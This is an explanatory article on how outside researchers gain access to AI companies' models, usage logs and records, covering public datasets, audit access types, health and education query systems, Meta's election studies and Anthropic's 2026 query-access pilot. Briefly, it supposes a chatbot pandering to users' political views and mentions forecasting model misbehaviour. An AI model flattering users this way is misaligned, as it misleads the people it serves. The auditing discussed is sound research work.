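# Researcher access to AI companies: submitting questions to developers and getting results back

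## Why outsiders need access and what they have now

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their most capable AI models on computers they control, and everyone else reaches those models over the internet. They also keep the records of how people use the models and the documents describing how staff built and tested them. Researcher access refers to arrangements that let people outside a company study its models, records or documents. Some arrangements give the outsider a special login to a model, or a desk inside the company. Under query access, the outsider writes a question or an analysis, the company runs it on data it keeps, and the outsider receives only a reviewed result.

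Outsiders want to study usage data, the models themselves and companies' internal records. Usage data are records of what people and AI models write and do in real conversations and coding sessions. Researchers can rarely use them to prove that one thing caused another, but as *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out, they are much closer to ordinary life than a designed experiment. Outsiders want to study the models to learn what the models can do and how they fail. Internal records are a company's non-public documents, test results, training data and monitoring logs, along with what its staff know.

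The people who ask for access come with different questions:

- An academic might ask how often people hand an AI work that affects others or is hard to undo.
- An evaluator, meaning an outside organisation that assesses a company's models or safety practices, might ask how much time each new model saves programmers. METR, a non-profit, is one.
- An auditor, who checks a system against a standard, might ask whether a chatbot panders to users who reveal their politics.
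- A regulator might ask which dangerous abilities a company tested for before a release, and what it did about the results.
- A journalist might ask when staff first noticed that users were growing attached to a chatbot.

In a 2026 pilot run by Anthropic (2026), a Stanford group and METR used real usage data to investigate versions of the academic's and the evaluator's questions. Most researchers have no such arrangement. They can read what companies publish, download public collections of conversations, or pay for access to a model and test it.

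### What companies publish

Several companies report on how people use their products. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) draws on a sample of ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It covers accounts that individuals generally manage themselves, and a separate publication covers use inside organisations. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) switched from week-long samples to daily samples of conversations, which are detailed enough to show that Claude use follows the working week.

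These reports describe real use on a scale that no outsider can match, but the company picks the questions, the sample and the categories. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares how three companies sorted conversations using O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and tasks. Anthropic had Claude place about a million conversations in a hierarchy of O*NET tasks. Microsoft used GPT-4o to match 200,000 Copilot conversations to broader work activities. OpenAI used GPT-5 mini to match about a million ChatGPT conversations to those same activities, then reported the results at a coarser level. If one product appears to attract more of some kind of work than another, part of the difference may come from the sorting, and nobody outside the companies can re-sort the conversations to find out. Anka Reuel, a Stanford computer scientist, told Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really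 using AI* that "there is no independent source to corroborate it."

Companies also choose when to publish. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, studied posts on a Reddit forum and found that reports of emotional attachment to ChatGPT began rising almost immediately after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Their monitoring method could detect the increase by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged it. Reddit posts can show that a trend has started, but they are a poor guide to how many ChatGPT users it affects. Researchers would need OpenAI's own logs to measure that.

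### What public datasets contain

WildChat is the best-known public collection of chatbot conversations. Its creators offered free use of OpenAI's models through a website in exchange for permission to share users' conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls it "likely the best public dataset that exists", but warns that it over-represents heavy users compared with a random sample of logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

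According to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), the expanded WildChat collection holds nearly 4.7 million conversations from over 2.6 million users. Nearly 95% of those users have a single conversation, so the other 5% or so must account for close to half of the conversations. The user count is uncertain because researchers have to link conversations through a scrambled form of the IP address. Later parts of the collection also contain many near-identical prompts that look automated, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) left out everything from September 2024 onwards.

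WildChat also leans towards casual and creative use. During its pilot, Anthropic had outside researchers try their questions on WildChat first. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations.

Reweighting a public dataset to correct its mix of topics may leave most of the differences between its users and other groups in place. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) studied seven public collections of conversations from people who used free chatbots, compared models, shared their chats or did paid crowdwork. They removed telltale markers and trained a classifier on the users' messages alone to identify which collection a conversation came from. It was right 53% of the time, against 14% by chance. When the researchers matched pairs of datasets on topic, purpose, length and the way later messages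 followed earlier ones, accuracy on those pairs fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points, to between 75% and 83%, where chance is 50%.

Careful researchers limit their claims to what their data can support. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses three public collections to describe political requests, but does not estimate what share of all AI users make them. Pooling datasets adds variety, though the conversations still come from volunteers. Guo reports that the AI Observatory, which Reuel co-leads, combines 24,521 conversations from seven datasets and 52 models.

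How much outsiders lose by using public conversations instead of private ones depends on the research question. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI, tested both as a way to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in use. The researchers had three GPT-5-series models each write a new final reply to 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, and compared the rate of misbehaviour with the rate after release. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

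So the public data are useful, at least for chat. They may not work as well for other companies' models, because WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations. The comparison also did not cover agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. Only OpenAI could have run the comparison, because only OpenAI had the private data.

### What a paying customer can test

Anyone with a budget can also test a model directly, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send prompts and collect replies. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, interviewed 12 AI researchers about whether this access is sufficient for research. Interviewees thought it was sufficient for much testing of behaviour, apart from the cost. But seven of them, all based mainly in universities, described access as a major factor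 in which projects they pursued.

Eight interviewees complained that APIs withheld basic facts about the models. Bucknall and Trager give the example of a researcher who explained a model's behaviour on the assumption that its developer had trained it with human feedback. After publication, credible sources told the researcher that the developer had not, which undermined the explanation.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) automated a web browser and found that scores from an API do not reliably carry over to the chatbot that most people use. Browser automation is slow (the researchers capped themselves at 150 queries per three hours), and a platform's terms of service may forbid it even for research. Paid testing also cannot give researchers access to other people's conversations or the company's internal records.

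### Structured access

Structured access means any arrangement in which a company lets outsiders use or study a system within set limits, without handing it over. Toby Shevlane introduced the term in *Structured access* (2022) as a middle option between publishing a model for anyone to download and keeping it entirely private. Shevlane defined it as a way to release models safely, in which the developer sets up "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user" to stop the user from doing harm with the system or escaping the limits by modifying or copying it.

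An early example of outside access was GPT-3, which OpenAI kept on its own machines and offered through an API. Shevlane, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, observed that researchers had already used the API to study the model's truthfulness and biases, and that OpenAI could still withdraw or narrow access if serious harms appeared. A developer can't do this once it has published a model for download. Shevlane suggested going further and letting researchers submit code, have it run remotely on the model and receive the results, as some already do with health records. Query access uses the same basic idea, although Shevlane was thinking of models' inner workings rather than users' conversations. Shevlane also suggested that a neutral third party, instead of the developer, could decide which uses to permit.

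Bucknall and Trager then asked what researchers would need from such a scheme. They looked for "minimal sufficient access", the least that a given piece of research requires. In the 66 AI safety papers they reviewed, 26 of the 37 by company researchers relied on models built by the researchers' own organisation, compared with one of the 18 academic papers. They proposed a "research API" for trusted outsiders that would add, among other things, fuller information about each model, the probabilities behind its outputs, the ability to train it further, and a promise to keep old versions running.

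### Four types of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the terms that most later writing uses for types of access. The auditor's question about political pandering shows how these types differ.

| Type of access | What the outsider can see | How an auditor could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's outputs for chosen inputs | Pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the answers |
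| Grey-box | Some of the internals, such as output probabilities | Check whether the odds of the word "agree" shift with the user's stated politics |
| White-box | All of the internals, with the ability to train the model further | Test whether the model's internal activity registers the user's politics at all |
| Outside-the-box | The documents and data around the model | Find out whose ratings the company used in training, and whether those people leaned one way |

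Black-box testing can prove that a fault exists by producing an example, but it cannot prove that a fault is absent, because nobody can try every input. White-box access offers better evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues note that if no classifier could recover the user's politics from the model's internal representations, an auditor would have firmer grounds for thinking that the model does not pander to the user's politics. Prompting cannot replace outside-the-box access, which includes usage data and internal records.

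Black-box access still has value. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum an auditor should accept, because it at least yields concrete evidence about the system being audited.

### The gap between insiders and outsiders

In July 2026, Cleo Nardo argued in *Model access for third-parties* that outsiders increasingly cannot use the most capable AI models. Nardo is concerned mainly with outsiders who use AI to speed up their safety research, and secondarily with those who study the models. The post lists five causes of a widening gap between outsiders' access and that of company staff, in order of expected severity: companies never release their best models, release them late, add safeguards that restrict outsiders but not staff, price or ration them out of reach, or do not let outsiders tune them. Nardo wrote that, as of late June, the strongest internal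 models were not for sale, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had gone to some cyber-defenders but not to most safety researchers.

The core of the argument is that outsiders fall behind insiders because they receive models later. If Uplift(T) is the factor by which the best internal model speeds up work at time T, and outsiders receive models after a lag δ, then insiders are ahead by the ratio Uplift(T) / Uplift(T − δ). This ratio stays constant if uplift grows exponentially and rises over time if uplift grows faster than that. Nardo takes figures from a forecasting model by the AI Futures group. With a three-month lag, insiders in June 2028 would work at 2.8 times normal speed and outsiders at about 2. The figures would be 84 and 9 by February 2029, and 1,700 and 84 by May 2029. These are projections about software research, and Nardo expects them to overstate the gap for outsiders doing other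 kinds of work.

A commenter raised the hardest objection, asking how AI companies could keep their revenue growing without selling better models. Nardo conceded much of the point, putting the chance that wide release would end with the current generation at perhaps 10%, and suggested that companies could fund themselves through existing models, private demonstrations to investors or government money. The objection seems right about companies withholding new models entirely. It is weaker against delay and safeguards, because a company can still earn plenty from a model that it sells three months late with some functions blocked. What remains of the argument depends on whether AI progress is faster than exponential.

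Nardo may have underestimated the problem of safeguards. The post ranks them as a minor cause because researchers had not complained about them, but several did in the comments. One reported that cybersecurity safeguards had become "a huge issue" for research on controlling AI systems, and a METR researcher wrote that permanent safeguards like those on Anthropic's Claude Fable would badly hamper METR's measurements of AI research ability.

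### Privacy and secrecy

Every attempt to give outsiders more access faces two conflicts, the first of which is with users' privacy. People tell chatbots about their health, work and families, and deleting names does not make the logs safe to share. *AI Fiction in the Wild* recounts that WildChat's creators automatically removed names and email addresses from conversations that users had agreed to make public, but later studies still found sensitive information in them.

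Access also conflicts with company secrecy. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system. A leak could give trade secrets to a competitor, or a dangerous model to someone who would misuse it.

Both concerns are real, but a company can also use them to avoid scrutiny. In the mid-2010s most social media companies gave researchers extensive data through APIs. They cut back after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that Facebook cited privacy when it restricted what researchers could see, yet gave private companies less restricted data for free.

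## Query access compared with other ways of sharing data

Most of the danger to users' privacy comes from letting outsiders read individual records. Many research questions don't require that, as long as somebody else can do the work that involves the records. Five questions distinguish query access from other ways of sharing data:

1. Who holds the data?
2. Who writes the question?
3. Who runs it?
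4. Who sees the raw records?
5. Who checks the output before the researcher receives it?

The table compares query access with five alternatives. A query may be a one-sentence question that an AI model answers about every conversation in a sample, or several hundred lines of statistical code.

| Arrangement | Who holds the data | Who writes the question | Who runs it | Who sees raw records | Who checks the output |
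|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | Company | Outsider | Company | No outsider | Company or an intermediary |
| Public release | Anyone who downloads them | Outsider | Outsider | Everyone | Nobody |
| Data donation by users | Researcher | Outsider | Outsider | Researcher | Researcher |
| Research interface | Company, which sends out records on request | Outsider | Outsider | Researcher, within limits the company sets | Usually nobody, since the company filters the records first |
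| Secure room | Company or archive | Outsider | Outsider | Researcher, inside the room | The room's operator |
| Joint research with staff | Company | Outsiders and staff | Staff | Staff, and sometimes outsiders whom the company hires | Staff and outside co-authors |

Public release gives researchers the most freedom, because anyone can browse the data and repeat anyone else's analysis. But nobody can take back a dataset once people have downloaded it.

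Data donation does not need the company's agreement, at least in principle. Researchers at New York University built Ad Observer, a browser extension that let volunteers share the political ads they saw on Facebook. Nicholas (2024) recounts in *Grounding AI Policy* that Facebook shut the project down, citing its terms of service and a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission. The commission replied that the project did not breach the order, and criticised Facebook for using the order "as a pretext to advance other aims". Donation also has a sampling problem, since people with the interest and skill to donate their data may differ from other users.

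Research interfaces work best for material that users have already made public. A similar interface for chatbot logs would send researchers whole private conversations. *Decriminalizing same-sex relationships and its impact on social media discussions in Asia* used Facebook and Instagram posts from Meta's Content Library. Its authors do not share the posts, so readers who want to check the analysis have to apply to Meta for access. Meta can also close an interface. Tech Policy Press' *There Is More Online Election Discourse Than Ever But Researchers See Less* notes that Meta shut CrowdTangle, which many election researchers relied on, in the middle of the 2024 US election campaign, and calls the Content Library an insufficient substitute.

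In a secure room, often a remote login, researchers can see records but cannot take them away. The University of Michigan uses one to hold de-identified data from a large project on Facebook and the 2020 US election. According to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, one of the project's papers, researchers can apply to use the data to study elections or check the published findings.

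People sometimes use the same label for both secure rooms and query access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Privacy-Preserving Research Models Essential for Large Scale Education R&D Infrastructure* describes both the US Census Bureau's data centres and SafeInsights, an education project, as "trusted research environments". Approved researchers work with individual records at the census centres, but they never see any through SafeInsights.

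That difference affects the research as well as privacy. Someone in a secure room can browse the data, notice that a column seems wrong or that users behave in an unexpected way, and change the question. Under query access, the researcher has to know in advance what to ask, or go through another round of review after each mistake.

### OpenSAFELY

The most developed example of sending questions to data comes from English health care. OpenSAFELY is a publicly funded service for research on the records that family doctors keep. A team at the University of Oxford built it, and it runs inside the data centres of TPP and Optum, the two companies that supply most of the record systems. A study goes through these steps:

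1. The researcher obtains ethics approval and proposes a project, and NHS England, the national health body, decides whether to allow it.
2. The researcher writes the analysis using dummy data, which have the same structure as the real records but describe no real patients.
3. OpenSAFELY packages the finished code and runs it on the real records. A public log shows who requested the run, what it does and when it happened.
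4. The researcher views the resulting tables and graphs inside a secure viewer and asks for the release of the ones they need.
5. Two trained people separately mark each file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. A file comes out only after both have approved it.

Most requests for release take less than seven days. The checkers look for tables or graphs that could reveal something about an individual, and they do not see the raw records either.

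The designers built OpenSAFELY this way because they did not think removing names and addresses was enough to protect patients' privacy. In OpenSAFELY's example, someone with access to a full set of nameless records could find a celebrity's record by searching for medical facts that newspapers had reported. OpenSAFELY therefore treats even nameless records as if they could identify people.

Designers of query access to AI companies can learn at least as much from the division of labour as from the software. The record suppliers hold the data, NHS England approves the projects, and people from the Oxford team, the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and the University of Bristol have checked the outputs. No supplier decides whether a finding about its own product is released. Researchers must publish their code when they share their results, or within 12 months of first running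 it on real records if they never finish. Readers can therefore find out that someone investigated a question even if no results were published.

OpenSAFELY still depends on the companies that hold the records. It operates under formal directions from the health secretary, which at first covered research on COVID-19 and since 2025 have covered any health topic. But in January 2026 research access to Optum's records was temporarily closed because Optum and NHS England had not yet agreed on funding.

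### SafeInsights

SafeInsights uses a similar method for student data. Its data partners include learning platforms such as Khan Academy and ASSISTments, so it is closer to the situation of an AI company answering questions about its own product. Rice University in Texas hosts the project, and SafeInsights reports a $90 million investment from the US National Science Foundation.

A researcher picks a platform from a catalogue and sends it a short request. The platform judges whether the study is feasible and worthwhile, and can approve it, ask for changes or decline. After the legal and ethics paperwork, the researcher writes code using sample data. SafeInsights says the platform then tests the code for anything that might identify a student and makes sure it hides results for very small groups. The code runs inside the platform's secure enclave, a protected system that lets the code read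 the records without giving the researcher access to them. Automated checks and human reviewers inspect the results before the researcher gets them.

Unlike OpenSAFELY, SafeInsights leaves nearly every decision to the organisation that holds the data. It tells potential partners, "You decide what's shared, who accesses it, and which questions are answered." This promise probably helps recruit platforms that would otherwise share nothing. It also lets a platform turn down a study because it fears the answer, and the public materials describe no way to appeal.

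Reviewing also costs money. SafeInsights' *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that partners charge researchers for computing and for the staff time spent on proposals, code and outputs. These charges could keep out researchers with small budgets.

As of June 2026 the system was still under development. In *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*, Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2026) prepared an analysis of the kind the system is meant to run, but tested it on a public dataset of maths exercises instead of in an enclave. They compared four models that predict whether a student will get a problem right, and wrote their scripts to return only summary scores. On a student's first attempt at a skill, the two deep-learning models scored about 0.63, where 0.5 is random guessing, and the two older models scored 0.48 and 0.50. By the eighth attempt the gap had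 shrunk to about 0.02. This matched the 2021 study they had set out to repeat.

The test suggests that a researcher can answer a well-defined question without taking away any student's records. The test was a favourable case, though, because the team had an earlier analysis to copy. New questions usually involve more trial and error, which was a problem for an earlier enclave for data from online courses. Baker and Hutt's *MORF* (2025), a post-mortem on that system, lists difficulties in learning its core technologies among the factors that made it less useful to researchers.

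### Social Science One

Facebook's first large partnership with academics after the Cambridge Analytica scandal ran into a different problem, the quality of the data. Two American professors set up Social Science One in 2018 to broker research between companies and universities. It would help choose the researchers, and Facebook would supply the data. *A Call for a Public Health Agenda for Social Media Research* called it "a promising example of how such partnerships can work".

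The main dataset listed web links that people had shared on Facebook, with counts of how many users had viewed, clicked on and shared each one. Researchers had expected it in 2018 but did not get the full version until February 2020, partly because Facebook decided to add random noise to the counts to protect users. In September 2021, *The New York Times* reported that Facebook had apologised to researchers for leaving out about half of its US users. A researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy had noticed that the figures did not match a report Facebook had published on its most popular content.

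Facebook had put great effort into making the data private, but this did not ensure that the data were complete. Researchers could not check for missing users because they did not have the original logs. The error came to light only because Facebook had published other figures that overlapped with the dataset.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

In August 2020, Facebook (2020), which renamed itself Meta in 2021, announced a more ambitious project with 17 outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected political attitudes during that year's US election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the group and chose the other 15.

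The terms were meant to keep the academics independent. Facebook did not pay them, and they registered their hypotheses and methods in advance so that nobody could quietly drop an unwelcome result. Facebook could review papers and remove confidential or personal information, but it could not veto publication. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, adds that the academics proposed and selected the questions and designs, that the company could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and that the academic lead authors had the final say over what they wrote.

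In the experiments, some consenting users stopped using the platforms for a while. Others saw posts in chronological order instead of Meta's usual ranking, or got a feed without reshared posts. Meta's researchers handled the raw records and ran the analyses. The academics could inspect the code and ask Meta's researchers to try something while sharing their screen.

Judged by the five questions, this arrangement was close to query access. The main difference is that Meta's researchers were collaborators with their own opinions about the work. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* describes the company as closely involved in shaping the questions, methods and workflow, though the academics may still have had the final say.

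#### The observer's verdict

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's independent observer, spent more than 500 hours in its meetings and conducted 41 interviews. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta credited the academics with "full operational and intellectual independence". Wagner called it "independence by permission". He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but concluded that the project was not a model for future work between companies and universities.

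Wagner explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta funded the research but did not pay the academics. It also refused to let them invent new features and test whether those would reduce polarisation, so they could study only changes Meta was willing to make.

Another of Wagner's reasons was that the academics did not always know what they could ask for. The lead researchers on one paper asked Meta for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After the journal *Science* accepted the paper, one of the academics said it was a pity they had no network data. A Meta researcher replied that they could have done something with network data, since another paper in the same project was using a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding or a sign that Meta's staff were holding back. Former employees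 had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer what else was possible.

The order of the papers also mattered. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the platform experiments first, and told Wagner that they expected these to find the smallest effects. This made scientific sense, because experiments are quicker to analyse and can show cause and effect. But it meant that the first headlines, in July 2023, largely cleared Facebook of blame. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the papers added to evidence that key features of its platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected that this went beyond the findings, and Wagner agreed.

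Meta had influence without needing to tamper with a result, because it knew what the data contained, decided which experiments were possible and had its own publicity department. An AI company that answers outsiders' queries would have much the same advantages.

#### The dispute over the feed

A more serious challenge concerned the experiment that compared Meta's ranked feed with a chronological one between September and December 2020. The researchers reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one, and suggested that algorithms might not be the root cause of political polarisation.

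*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around the election, some to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The ranked feed was the experiment's control condition, so the baseline for comparison had changed partway through. The published paper on the experiment did not report this.

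Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect using the dataset of web links that Facebook created for Social Science One. They found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. A considerable part of the ranked feed's apparent advantage may therefore have come from temporary measures that Meta later withdrew.

The estimate is rough because Bagchi and colleagues defined untrustworthy content differently from the original study, and the dates do not line up exactly. They also noted that misinformation may have surged around the election, in which case the changes could have had a larger effect than 24%. But the basic objection does not depend on the exact number. Readers took the paper to be about Facebook's normal algorithm, which Facebook was not using for part of the study.

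*Science* published an editorial warning readers about the problem, but its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, said that no correction was warranted. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, quoting *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers about what it was doing. If so, the academics share responsibility for the omission. The original paper acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but it did not say that the system had changed during the study, which would have been much more informative.

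The argument continued into late 2025. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), who had both worked on the project, rejected a claim that the academics had let Meta control how they coded their variables. They agreed, however, that companies have too much power over access to data. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* answered that studies which rely on a platform's own classifiers and categories are hard for others to replicate, and that none of the original publications had explicitly mentioned the emergency changes.

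Critics have also compared the project's statistical standards with those in Meta's other research. In one of the 2020 experiments, votes for Donald Trump were 2.6% lower among people who left the platform. This result was significant at the usual 0.05 cut-off (p = 0.015), but not after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes (p = 0.076). *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* contrasts this with an internal Meta study that used a cut-off of 0.1 when it measured benefits to well-being. The contrast is weak evidence against the 2020 project, since such corrections are standard when a study tests many outcomes. It is a better reason to check which cut-off a company used before comparing its favorable and unfavorable findings.

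The dispute over the feed shows most clearly why researchers with query access need a dated list of product changes along with their results. The academics had registered their plans and could read every line of code, but readers could not have learned from either precaution that the product had changed. The same problem can arise with chatbot logs. If a company replaces its model or rewrites the model's instructions halfway through a sample, users may appear to have changed their behaviour when in fact the chatbot changed.

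### The 2024 proposal for AI usage data

In an August 2024 report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit in Washington, Nicholas applied lessons from social media to chatbots. The report found that no AI company had yet publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers. Companies let outsiders test what their products could do, but offered almost no information on how people used them.

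Nicholas gave three reasons why policymakers needed that information. The first was to learn which risks were common. For example, parents and teachers had expected ChatGPT to cause a wave of cheating, but early research found that high school students were cheating no more than before.

The second reason was to weigh one harm against another. After researchers found that chatbots often gave wrong answers about US elections, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering any election questions. Without knowing how many people had asked Gemini about elections and what they had asked, nobody outside Google could tell whether the ban had prevented more harm by stopping misinformation than it had caused by blocking useful answers.

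The third was to find harms that nobody had predicted. When children began eating laundry detergent capsules, people could see it on social media and health officials could respond. If a chatbot recommended something equally strange, it would do so in private conversations.

The report proposed three routes:

- **Data donation.** Companies would let users send their chat histories to researchers, through an interface, a download or an option in the product. Users would give consent, but the sample might be skewed.
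- **Transparency reports.** Companies would publish statistics on use, especially in areas such as health and education, and would answer questions from outside experts. This carries little privacy risk, but a company can turn the reports into marketing.
- **Direct access.** Companies would let researchers study the logs themselves with technical protection. One option was a clean room, a monitored system that lets outsiders analyse data without seeing the raw records. Another was differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide any one person's contribution.

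In the report, query access is a variant of direct access in which companies would run "queries on behalf of researchers". Nicholas discussed it only briefly, was unsure whether any form of direct access could protect privacy well enough, and recommended running pilots to find out.

Nicholas was firmer about the terms for a research interface, arguing that companies should not have final approval over publications or block research because it might hurt their brand. They should also publish their rules for approving projects, and could involve neutral third parties in the decisions. These conditions make just as much sense for query access, where the company has even more control over what the researcher receives.

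Since then, companies have adopted transparency reports more than anything else. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, publish them regularly. Nicholas also wanted companies to answer questions from outside experts, which is much less common.

Donation still relies heavily on researchers' own tools, such as the website that produced WildChat. Anthropic's 2026 pilot is the clearest case of a company adopting the third route. In the pilot, the company ran queries for researchers, the option Nicholas had mentioned only in passing.

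### The 2025 studies of ChatGPT

Between the proposal and the pilot, OpenAI and outside co-authors published two large studies of ChatGPT use. Both studies protected privacy in ways that resemble query access, but they were joint research.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) was a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The team used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, and surveyed over 4,000 users. A separate 28-day trial assigned nearly 1,000 volunteers to use ChatGPT in different ways. The trial let the outside researchers test whether a style of use affected people's well-being, which they could not have done with usage data alone.

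*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) has the Harvard economist David Deming as a co-author, but most of its authors worked at OpenAI. Classifiers sorted conversations by topic and purpose, and nobody on the research team read users' messages. To study users' occupation and education, the team used a data clean room that reported results only for groups of at least 100 users.

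*How People Use ChatGPT* limited access to raw records more strictly than query access has to, since even the company's own researchers on the project did not read the messages. The biggest difference from query access is that, in both studies, outsiders and OpenAI staff decided together what to ask and co-authored the paper. That suits an academic whose interests overlap with the company's. It is much less useful to someone who suspects that the product is harming people and wants to test the idea without first persuading the company's researchers to become co-authors.

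Checking the output also stayed within the partnership. An outside co-author can object to a misleading chart or refuse to sign the paper, which is a real safeguard. But other researchers could not have OpenAI run a competing set of categories on the same conversations. Anthropic's pilot came closer to this by letting outside groups write their own questions.

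## How the 2026 Anthropic Insights pilot worked

Anthropic's pilot began in February 2026 with three partners: METR, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab. Each group wrote its own questions about how people use Claude. Anthropic ran them through Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), a tool in which Claude answers set questions about many conversations. The outside researchers saw only grouped answers and had no access to the conversations.

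This section follows one question through the pilot. Researchers at Stanford wanted to know whether people use AI only for low-stakes work, such as throwaway notes, or also for work that could go badly wrong, such as contracts. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes each stage of the pilot. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the Stanford study and includes the full wording of the question.

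### Choosing partners and agreeing terms

Anthropic chose the three groups itself. It wanted expertise that its own staff lacked, already had relationships with the groups, and trusted them to cope with the problems of a pilot. That was a sensible way to start, but it means the pilot doesn't show how Anthropic would treat a group it didn't know or a known critic.

Anthropic then wrote a research primer explaining the pilot's goals and the technical details researchers needed to design a study the tool could support. The academics in Meta's 2020 election project had no such guide, as far as the observer's account shows, and did not always know what they could ask for.

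Each group also had a collaboration agreement with Anthropic. The group controlled the research questions and the study design, and Anthropic could review the work on four grounds:

- users' privacy
- information that could help people break Anthropic's usage policies
- Anthropic's confidential information
- the accuracy of the research

Anthropic had no say over anything else in the findings, and the agreements explicitly let the groups publish results that were inconvenient for the company. Anthropic's review rights are still wider than Meta's were in 2020, when Meta could remove only confidential or personal information. Accuracy is the easiest of the four grounds to stretch, because a company could present almost any disagreement about what a result means as a dispute over accuracy. Anthropic reports that it used this ground to request some corrections to how researchers described its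 tool.

### Writing the question

A group's request consisted of a research proposal and a configuration, which is the full set of facets and settings for a run of the tool. A facet is one question to be answered about every conversation in the sample. Depending on the facet, Claude can answer by choosing from a list, giving a number on a scale or writing a sentence. Ordinary software can answer some facets without Claude, such as how many messages the user sent.

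The Stanford researchers each drew up themes from earlier studies of how people work with AI and with each other, then combined them. They ended up with 17 facets, 15 of which they developed themselves. The other two recorded the type of request and the country.

For the question about stakes, they told the model to consider how hard the outcome would be to undo, how many people would see it, and how much harm an error would do. The model then had to choose one of five labels:

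| Label | Meaning | Example from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Private, easy to undo, minimal impact | Personal notes |
| Operational | Affects an internal team, moderate impact | A code review |
| Consequential | Affects outsiders, is hard to undo or has a high internal impact | A client email that needs careful wording |
| High stakes | Irreversible, or has a major public, financial or legal impact | A contract with legal liability |
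| Not applicable | No task with clear stakes | Casual chat |

For a separate open-ended facet, Claude described the high-stakes task in one sentence. Claude first answered a yes-or-no screener question, so that the facet applied only to conversations with a high-stakes task.

Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, which studies how AI affects people, then reviewed each configuration with the researchers. Anthropic says its advice was technical. It assessed the proposals for legal risk but, by its own account, did not steer them based on whether the findings would make the company look good. Shao and colleagues credit their lead author with working with Anthropic's team to "refine and validate the facets". The outside researchers chose what to ask but did not settle the wording alone. They probably needed some help, because the tool was unfamiliar to them and is sensitive to small changes in phrasing.

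### The trial run on WildChat

Nobody outside Anthropic could check answers against real Claude conversations, so the groups practised on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. For each facet, the Stanford researchers labelled 10 WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The labels agreed 56% of the time at first, and the researchers made the questions more precise until agreement reached 100%. That figure is weak evidence of accuracy on new conversations, because the researchers had adjusted the questions to fit the ones they had labelled.

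Anthropic also supplied a set of 10,000 WildChat conversations for a trial of the tool itself. Here the researchers wanted to know whether each facet separated conversations into different categories or put nearly all of them in one. They measured this with normalised entropy:

H_norm = H / log K, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

K is the number of categories and pᵢ is the share of conversations in category i. The score is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if the labels are equally common. The question about stakes scored 0.75. The score was used to test whether the question would be informative. It doesn't measure whether the labels were right, since a model that picked labels at random would score close to 1.

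In the trial, the model also tended to choose 3 on facets scored from 1 to 5, so the researchers extended three of the scales to 6, which left no middle value.

The groups could revise their configurations one last time after seeing the WildChat results. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams then reviewed the final versions against the standards they apply to the company's own research.

### How the tool answers a question

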